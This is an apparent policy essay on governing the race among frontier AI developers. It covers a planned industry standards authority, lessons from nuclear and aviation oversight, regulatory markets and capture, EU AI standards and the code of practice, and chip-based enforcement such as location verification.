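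The voluntary stage is the weakest part of the plan, because careless developers can stay away. Amodei would skip it and wants a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, a position that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts with Hassabis's proposal. Altman and Nadella publicly supported Hassabis's gentler version, according to Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally be at work "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

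### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's 12 September essay called for coordination, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

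The companies had wanted the government involved. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that report, says that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but that the order stalled when Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

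The authority would set rules for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing agency, had the resources to do all the testing, but they had not settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

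The companies had not announced a launch by early December 2026. The table compares their plan, as reported in September, with the two models it is based on.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Government oversight | The SEC | Federal | None |
| Inspection | Examines every member | Tests every frontier model | May leave the testing to others |
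| Power to stop a sale | Yes | Yes, once testing is compulsory | None announced |
| Power to slow the industry | No | Could coordinate a slowdown | None announced |

The planned authority lacks almost everything that makes FINRA's rules binding. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the authority's enforcement powers remain unspecified. If it has none, it will be another voluntary pact without sanctions, though better staffed. If it tried to coordinate a slowdown without federal supervision, its members would face antitrust problems.

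The authority could still help by certifying auditors, since a common list would stop companies from choosing an undemanding auditor under the White House accord. But the accord's deadline for appointing auditors will probably pass before the authority can certify any.

### What reactors and aircraft teach

The strongest evidence for self-regulation comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an inspectorate that American utilities founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant and grades it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so an executive whose plant did badly has to face all the others. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance premiums.

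In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how much INPO's peer pressure depended on the state. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a damning letter about its management, and the top executives left.

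Between 1980 and 2000, unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year to fewer than one, and reactors' output rose from 56 to 88 per cent of their maximum. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO achieved, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) attributes a rise of about 10 per cent in some reactors' output to changes in the electricity market. INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a hole that neither INPO nor the Commission had noticed, where acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner lining.

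Cooperation was easier for nuclear utilities than it is for AI developers. Most utilities were regional monopolies when they set up INPO, so one that cut corners could not take its neighbour's customers, and they could share what they learned without helping a rival. An accident at one plant also threatened them all. Each utility therefore had little to gain by cutting corners alone, and INPO mainly had to assure it that the others would cooperate.

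The offshore oil industry is a closer match, because its companies compete and guard their technology. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO, and warned that the American Petroleum Institute could not reliably set standards while it was also the industry's main lobbyist. The industry nevertheless set up its safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute.

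Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a manufacturer inspects itself while racing a competitor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work because it cannot afford enough engineers. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. Boeing was hurrying to finish the 737 MAX because a new Airbus was taking its customers. It had also promised one airline a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

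By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a survey that year, 39 per cent of the Boeing certification staff who responded reported undue pressure. During development, Boeing gave the plane's flight-control software more power to push the nose down, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

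Delegation has not always led to disaster. The FAA delegated work to manufacturers throughout the period from February 2009 to January 2025, when no U.S. airline had a passenger crash that killed more than one person. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more control over who does the delegated work, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with the people doing it.

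Industry paid for the inspections in both cases, so the source of the money explains little of the difference between them. The inspectors differed in whom they answered to. A Boeing engineer who delayed the plane angered an employer that was losing sales, while an INPO inspector could fail a plant without losing their job. An auditor that an AI developer hires for itself falls somewhere between the two. A body that collects a compulsory levy from every developer and assigns the inspectors would be closer to INPO, because no developer could punish an inspector by taking its business elsewhere.

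### Regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, who helped to identify the five factors that favour cooperation, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose letting developers choose their regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), their plan is for a government to set the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short.

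Competition gives a private regulator a reason to invent better tests, because developers will prefer one that proves a model safe more cheaply or quickly. A private regulator can also pay higher salaries than a government agency can. The danger is that developers will prefer a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. American officials had formally recognised these agencies but did little to check their accuracy.

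This danger is unusually large in frontier AI because there are so few developers. Suppose a private regulator has *n* clients, each of which pays the same fee. If it fails a client's model, that client moves to a competitor. If it passes a dangerous model, the government finds out with probability *a* and withdraws its licence, so it loses all *n* clients. Failing a dangerous model therefore loses it fewer clients on average only when *an* is greater than 1. A regulator with ten clients will be honest if the government catches more than one in ten of the dangerous models it passes. With two clients, the government must catch more than half, and with one client even certain detection is not quite enough. About five companies work at the frontier, so several competing regulators could not have more than one or two clients each unless they also served smaller developers. A single compulsory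 body avoids the problem because its clients cannot switch to a competitor.

Governments would also struggle to judge private regulators by results. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year, and a bad one lets it rise to 1 in 100. Over ten years, the good one has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no disaster and the bad one has a 90 per cent chance, so a decade without a disaster would barely help a government tell them apart. The government would have to look at lesser incidents or repeat some of the tests, so it would still need its own experts.

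The government would also have to be careful about how it paid private regulators. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model a market for private regulators in *Both Eyes Open* and warn against paying them only when they catch unsafe companies. Developers would adjust their conduct to the amount of scrutiny, and regulators would have little reason to improve their tests. The paper recommends paying regulators whether or not they catch anyone, unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

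Lawmakers have proposed two versions of the idea. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits if its model injured somebody. The bill did not pass that year. The defence would have made it harder for some victims to win in court, and a developer that doubted it would ever be sued had little reason to join. The July version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress is closer to Hadfield and Clark's design because it would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier.

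### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. This can happen without bribery. Suppose a weak rule is worth $200 million to each of five developers and costs 300 million people $10 each. The public loses $3 billion, three times what the developers gain. But each developer would spend up to $200 million to get the rule, while hardly anybody would write a letter to save $10. The regulator then hears mostly from developers, who also know the most about the technology, and its staff may hope to work for them later.

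Capture can produce rules that are too weak for the companies that write them, too strict for everyone else, or both. Suppose a safety test costs $50 million a year. That is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $30 billion, but a fifth of revenue for one earning $250 million. If the test drives out a small rival that would have taken 1 per cent of the large developer's sales, the large developer keeps $300 million in revenue by spending $50 million, so it might support the test even if it made nobody safer.

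This is roughly what the Canadian developer Cohere suspects. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes for business customers with the companies it accuses, so it has its own interest in weaker rules. The charge could still be right, because the three founders would be writing rules for their competitors.

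Open-source developers have more reason to worry. 李 reports that some people feared the authority would become a barrier to entry and exclude these developers from setting the standards. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so an honest body might ask for stricter tests before such a release. A company that sells access to a closed model would ask for the same tests to get rid of a free competitor. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the body had required the tests for safety or to protect such companies.

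### Boards, overseers and open doors

Hassabis's first safeguard against capture is an independent board. FINRA's rules likewise require more governors from outside the industry than from within it. Independence is harder to achieve in AI, where many of the best-qualified people have worked for a frontier developer or depend on one for access. The reported candidates for scientific adviser include METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A board also needs its own budget, because it will not stay independent for long if the body's members can cut their contributions after an unwelcome decision.

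A government overseer can reject rules that protect members instead of the public, and it gives excluded companies somewhere to appeal. But the overseer can become a tool of whoever is in power. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing in place of a regulator that the White House controls. FINRA's structure offers a partial solution. The SEC reviews FINRA's decisions but does not run its daily business, and by law no more than three of the SEC's five commissioners may come from the same party. The companies' present plan avoids political control by having no public overseer, so nobody can overrule them.

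Open membership addresses part of Cohere's complaint. Under Hassabis's plan, any developer whose model reaches the threshold would join on the same terms, and start-ups below it would owe nothing. The body could also charge members according to their size, as FINRA does. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would take $30 million from a developer earning $30 billion and $250,000 from one earning $250 million. This would share the body's costs fairly, but a small developer approaching the frontier would still have to pay for its own safety work.

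Equal terms matter less to developers who join after the founders have set them. Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on the board from the start. The companies' working group had not decided who could join its authority, and it expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments. These developers would avoid the tests at first, but might later have to pass tests their competitors had written.

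## Do technical standards restrain a race or only coordinate it?

Who writes a test matters only if companies have a reason to pass it. Most technical standards are voluntary, and the AI standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has announced no power to enforce its own. Companies still follow thousands of standards without any threat, because they gain by doing what everyone else does. An AI safety standard would work as easily only if companies gained nothing by ignoring it.

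### When a standard enforces itself

Suppose companies A and B are each choosing a format for reporting AI incidents. A has built its software around format X and B around format Y. Customers can compare the two companies only if both use the same format.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| **A uses Y** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

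If a committee publishes X as the standard, B will probably follow it, even though B would prefer Y. If A uses X, B gets 2 by using X too and nothing by holding out for Y. B does better with X as long as it thinks A is more than 60 per cent likely to use it, and publication alone may persuade B of that. Shipping containers work this way. A shipping line is free to build containers of an unusual size, but few cranes, ships or lorries could handle them.

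Now suppose the standard calls for a month of safety tests before every release. The payoffs are those of the original two-company game.

| | B runs the tests | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs the tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A skips them** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Publishing this standard doesn't change the payoffs, so A still gains 1 by skipping the tests, whatever B does. Something else, such as a fine or the loss of customers, has to reduce the payoff from skipping them by more than 1.

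Abbott and Snidal drew much the same distinction in *International 'Standards' and International Governance* (2001). They argued that companies can usually settle standards that only coordinate among themselves, but that standards meant to protect outsiders from harm tend to need governments.

Even without a penalty, a precise standard can help companies that expect to deal with each other for years. "Run these tests for 30 days" is much easier to check than "take care". In the repeated game, companies that value next month's payoff at 0.7 of this month's can sustain an agreement only if they notice a breach within three months. A standard that cut the delay in noticing a breach from five months to two would save the agreement.

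### How a committee writes one

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, which nominate experts to write drafts. The experts revise a draft until they reach consensus, which means the absence of sustained opposition from any important interest, not unanimity. The national bodies then vote. An ISO draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

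Consensus works well for choosing between two competing formats, because the companies behind them lose money until they agree. It works less well for safety tests, because a company that doesn't want a test avoids it for as long as the argument continues, and can usually find a respectable technical objection.

Experts generally need an employer to pay for their time on standards committees, so large companies are well represented. OpenAI takes part in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI and in a consortium led by the American standards agency, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the 143 members of the European committee that writes AI standards came from companies or consultancies. These members often know the technology best, and a committee without them might write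 tests that nobody could run, but they also have the most to lose from strict tests.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The table lists five ways in which outsiders can make a company pay for ignoring a standard.

| Route | Who applies the pressure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | A regulator | European law presumes that a toy is safe in the respects covered by official standards if it meets them |
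| Procurement | A large buyer | American federal agencies protect sensitive data only with encryption products that have passed a government standard |
| Insurance | An insurer | Fire insurers backed the laboratory, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories and tests electrical goods |
| Reasonable care | A court | A judge may treat a company that ignored a standard as negligent |
| Contract | A business partner | Shops that take payment cards must follow the card networks' security rules |

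Courts give a standard some force even if no law mentions it, but they do not have to accept that following it was enough care. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 an appeals court held the owners of these two liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An AI developer that followed a weak standard could be held liable for the same reason.

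Contracts can make a private standard nearly compulsory. In 2004 the main card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, issued the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, whose rules include encrypting card numbers and limiting who can see them. No US federal law requires shops to follow it. But a shop can take cards only through a bank, and the bank's contract with the networks makes the bank responsible for the shop's compliance. When a shop breaks the rules, the network fines the bank, which passes the fine on to the shop. The largest shops need a full assessment every year, while most small ones assess themselves.

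A shop that lost the right to take cards would lose most of its customers, which would cost it far more than complying. Yet Verizon, which sells assessments, found that only 28 per cent of the organisations it studied had kept up full compliance in 2019. Passing an assessment doesn't guarantee security. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, and within three months thieves had taken 40 million card numbers from it.

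The closest thing frontier developers have to a card network is the cloud companies that rent them computing power, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud company could refuse to serve a developer that skipped its tests. But banks and card networks lose money when thieves steal card numbers, whereas a cloud company would bear little of the harm from a dangerous model and would give up billions of dollars in revenue by cutting off a large customer. Google and Microsoft also build AI themselves, and all three have invested in developers. If they acted together, the developer could sue them under antitrust law for organising a boycott.

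### Europe waits for its standards

The European Union has relied on presumption of conformity for AI more heavily than anyone else. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or controls a medical device, and leaves the details to standards. A company may prove by other means that it meets the law. But if it follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal), regulators must presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

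The job went to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes most of the delays listed below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the missed deadline to August 2025, which the standards bodies also miss |
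| October 2025 | The standards bodies adopt emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | A new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the rules on high-risk systems |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first harmonised standard in the Official Journal |

The original timetable was unrealistic. The Commission gave the standards bodies 23 months to cover ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, when ISO usually needs about three years for a single standard. The AI Act became law more than a year after the request, so the committee started work on standards for a text that legislators were still changing.

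The emergency measures show how hard it is to speed up consensus. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC also cut the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

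Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators delayed the rules for high-risk AI so that companies would have the necessary standards and guidance before the rules took effect. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply in December 2027. Rules for AI built into other regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The law firm Cooley notes that the change came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the first of the old deadlines.

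When a law depends on a technical standard, the people drafting the standard can delay the law by working slowly. Nobody has shown that companies deliberately delayed the European work, but they have a clear incentive to do so. If the rules cost a company €1 million a month, a delay of 16 months saves it €16 million. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail, but the Commission would then need the technical experts it had hoped to borrow from industry.

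EN 18286, the only harmonised standard so far, specifies how companies should organise quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it applies to providers of AI systems in any sector. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, 41 months after the original request.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

European standards bodies also make choices that look more political than technical. The AI Act requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be acceptable but doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the real rule-making would therefore happen in standards committees, where legislators have no vote and few groups that defend fundamental rights have the resources to take part.

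The process has some safeguards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission examines each finished standard and cites it only if it accurately reflects the law. A 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court also gave the public a right of access to harmonised standards, which the standards bodies had previously sold.

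Outsiders still find it hard to follow the drafting of the EU's AI standards. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Aviation has a better division of labour. Regulators decided that a failure likely to destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Industry committees then wrote standards for showing that a design meets that target. A legislature could likewise decide what chance of a catastrophe from frontier AI is tolerable, and leave a committee to work out how to estimate that chance. No government has yet named such a figure, so a committee writing a complete safety standard would have to choose one itself or avoid the question.

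### A code in place of a standard

High-risk systems have little to do with the race among frontier developers. The AI Act covers those developers' models separately, as general-purpose AI, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. It relies instead on a code of practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from about a thousand participants. The code appeared in July 2025, more than two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

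The code is voluntary, but signing it brings benefits. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they follow the code. A company that does not sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. But the European Parliament's briefing notes that only a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption of conformity, so a signatory has less protection than a company that follows such a standard.

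Kroet (2025) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI were among the first 26 signatories. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

Meta's refusal to sign the code did less damage than it would have done to a purely voluntary pact, because the Act binds Meta anyway. Signing mostly changes how a company proves that it complies. The code is therefore easier to sustain than the pledges of 2023 and 2024, which placed no obligations on companies that refused to join.

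The benefits of signing may also weaken the penalties. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. In the earlier example, a company gains $250 million by skipping tests, and the largest European fine, $900 million, deters it only if the chance of detection is above 28 per cent. If a signatory's fine is a quarter smaller, the chance has to be above 37 per cent, so the discount is worthwhile only if the code makes detection at least a third more likely. It might, because a regulator can check a specific commitment more easily than a general duty.

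How far the safety chapter restrains a developer depends on how much risk the developer chooses to accept. A signatory must set its own risk limit in advance, assess each model against it, and not go ahead if the model exceeds it. A careful company and a careless one can therefore both comply, and the careless one will release its models sooner.

Some of the other commitments are hard to verify. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to one of them, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Companies must say who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the system works. They must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An inspector can quickly check who holds these roles, but would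 need much longer to find out whether anyone in the company listens to them.

### What an ISO certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known international standard for managing AI. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can adopt it. The standard requires a policy on AI, named people responsible for it, regular assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits, and reviews by senior management. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where data came from. An organisation may leave out a control if it explains why.

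To get a certificate, the organisation hires an outside firm, which reads its documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Its auditor was Schellman, whose chief executive later criticised the White House accord.

A certificate shows that an auditor found a developer using a system for identifying and handling risks, not that any particular model is safe. The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities and no minimum score on any test. A developer could assess a model, find a serious danger, record that senior managers accepted it, and release the model without losing its certificate. The developer also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a customer has to read the scope to find out whether it includes, say, research on unreleased models.

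The European Union could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. That standard helps an organisation manage risks in light of its own objectives, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. BSI (2026), the British standards body, which sells standards and training, told companies that existing management standards do not match what the Act requires of a provider. The committee behind EN 18286 therefore built its standard around the Act's own list of requirements.

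Management standards can still change behaviour. Potoski and Prakash found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) that American factories certified to ISO 14001, the equivalent for environmental management, reduced their pollution more than uncertified factories. The chemical industry's less successful Responsible Care programme had no outside audits in its early years. But *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified plants differed in how thoroughly they applied the standard, which their certificates did not show, and that the thorough ones had better environmental records.

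Better evidence on auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement at about half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

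The Gujarat auditors measured the same pollutants against the same limits under both systems, so a standard's value can depend less on its wording than on who chooses and pays the auditor. Under ISO/IEC 42001, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which is the weaker arrangement, although national accreditation bodies supervise the firms that issue certificates.

### OpenAI's proposal for global standards

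On 21 September 2026, OpenAI called on the United States to lead other countries in developing standards for frontier models. Its proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, emphasizes recursive self-improvement. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company wants CAISI, the US testing agency, to coordinate the work with safety institutes in other countries.

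*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists three subjects the standards could cover. Each combines something companies would gladly agree on with something that would burden them.

| Subject | What companies gain by sharing | What a company may gain by avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards self-improvement | A common way to measure it | Revealing how far its own research has got |
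| Human oversight | A common list of processes that need review | Halting fast automated research until a person has reviewed it |
| Incidents | A common scale of severity | Reporting its own accidents |

The proposal would do much for the middle column and little for the right-hand one. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. These terms make an agreement easier to reach, including with countries that would never accept American inspectors, but the standards could not restrain a developer until a government made them law.

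In July, Altman had suggested a stronger inducement. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes a plan for a forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Access to advanced AI would serve the same purpose as access to a card network. The offer of access could influence countries and companies that need someone else's models, but not the few developers that already have their own.

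OpenAI has since moved closer to a standard that would slow companies down. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show, at each one, that their safeguards are adequate before continuing. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. It also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this somewhat weakened its competitive position. If so, it has an interest in a rule that would make its rivals pause too.

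### Can a standard come before the science?

Older safety standards mostly recorded what engineers already knew. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, after decades of explosions. By then engineers could measure the pressure in a boiler and calculate how thick its walls had to be, so states could write the code into law with some confidence that it would work.

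Nobody can do the equivalent for a frontier model. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, list several reasons, including AI's dependence on its training data and the immaturity of methods for evaluating it. They also note that AI systems behave partly at random. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks. A test of 100 tasks would miss the problem 90 per cent of the time, and a tester would need about 3,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, the model would do it about 1,000 times a day. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

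In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it thinks developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable. But OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new kinds of behaviour.

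A premature standard could do harm. If it relied on one test, developers would train their models to pass that test. A committee that takes three years to revise a document also could not keep up with models that change every few months, and a company might use its certificate to fend off stricter demands. But developers are already deciding which models are safe enough to train and release, using methods no more mature than those a standard would adopt. A standard could at least require them to state how many times they ran each test, how often the model failed, and what they would have done if it had failed more often. Rivals and regulators could then see how much evidence lay behind each decision, even if nobody yet knew how much evidence was enough.

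## Can rules built into software and chips replace courts and standards?

A developer can ignore a voluntary standard, or break a law and hope nobody notices. Code-based regulation would use software or hardware to make breaking a rule difficult or impossible. For example, an AI chip might be designed not to run a model that has not passed required tests.

### Four ways to change behaviour

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Architecture is the physical world, natural or built, including walls, locks and roads. Its equivalent in computing is code, the software and hardware that determine what a user can do. Lessig's *Code v2* (2006) shows how a government could use each of the four constraints to get more drivers to wear seat belts. The last column applies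 the constraints to AI.

| Constraint | To get drivers to wear seat belts | To get developers to test their models |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Require belts | Fine companies that skip the tests |
| Norms | Run a campaign against driving without one | Encourage researchers to shun careless companies |
| Market | Subsidise cheaper insurance for people who wear them | Buy only tested models |
| Architecture | Require cars that won't start until the driver buckles up | Require chips that won't run untested models |

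Second Life, a virtual world in which users could fly, illustrates Lessig's claim that code regulates. Landowners there could keep others out of the first 15 metres above their property. The software made trespassing in that space impossible, whereas real-world law may punish a trespasser afterwards. The company that ran Second Life had chosen this rule and could change it.

A government can regulate people indirectly by telling companies what code to write. This is easiest when there are few companies to regulate. Lessig noted in 1999 that two companies made 90 per cent of web browsers and were too prominent to hide from a regulator. Similarly, Nvidia and a handful of other companies design nearly all advanced AI chips.

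### Preventing an act or punishing it

A lock is more certain than a fine, since it needs no police or courts to work. But if a lock sometimes fails, companies still have a reason to try to get past it unless they expect a penalty for trying. Suppose a lock stops a share *v* of attempts to rush in the two-company game, and a company that it stops gets the same payoff as if it had taken care. An attempt then gains the company 1 − *v* on average, so the expected penalty must exceed 1 − *v* to deter it. If the lock stops nine attempts in ten, an expected penalty just over 0.1 is enough, while without the lock it would have to exceed 1.

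Locks also remove discretion. Cato Unbound, an online journal of debate, compares a speed limit with a speed bump. The bump makes drivers slow down but may also delay an ambulance, which a police officer enforcing the limit could let through. Lessig gives the graver example of the crews assigned to launch American nuclear missiles. The army found them unreliable in tests. Wiring every missile to a single button would have been more certain, but it would have removed the people who might refuse a mistaken order.

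If a chip wrongly blocks a company, the company loses time while it appeals, whereas it could usually appeal a fine before paying. In a race between AI developers, that lost time may be the worst penalty.

Finally, a physical or technical barrier works even on people who don't know it exists, so a government can use one to hide what it is doing. In 1948 the US Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing property deeds that barred sales to black buyers. Lessig describes how local governments then used highways and railway tracks to keep neighbourhoods apart, which made segregation look like the residents' own choice. He doesn't object to indirect regulation when its source is plain, as it is with a speed bump. By the same reasoning, a government that puts rules into AI chips should publish what the chips check and who ordered the checks.

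### What exists and what is only a design

Most proposed mechanisms for AI developers would detect a breach, but someone else would have to punish it. Only an operating licence would directly stop a chip from working.

| Proposal | What it could enforce | What exists in 2026 | What is only a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reports | Limits on where chips may go | Demonstrations on Nvidia chips | Checks on every exported chip |
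| Operating licences | Limits on who may use a chip, and for how long | Processors with features that customers pay to unlock | AI chips that stop without a current permit |
| Attestation of computing | A cap on the size of a training run | Chips that prove their identity and what basic software they run | Chips that keep a reliable record of whole training runs |
| Cryptographic proof | A developer's declared plans | Sealed commitments, and proofs about single outputs | Proofs that cover a frontier training run |
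| Automatic commitments | Promises that software can check | Automatic penalties on cryptocurrency networks | A pact of this kind between AI developers |

### Chips that report their location

The most developed proposal aims to catch smugglers who evade American export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) includes one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

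Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method for checking where a chip is. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so the realistic limit is about 1,000 kilometres. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, which may cause false alarms.

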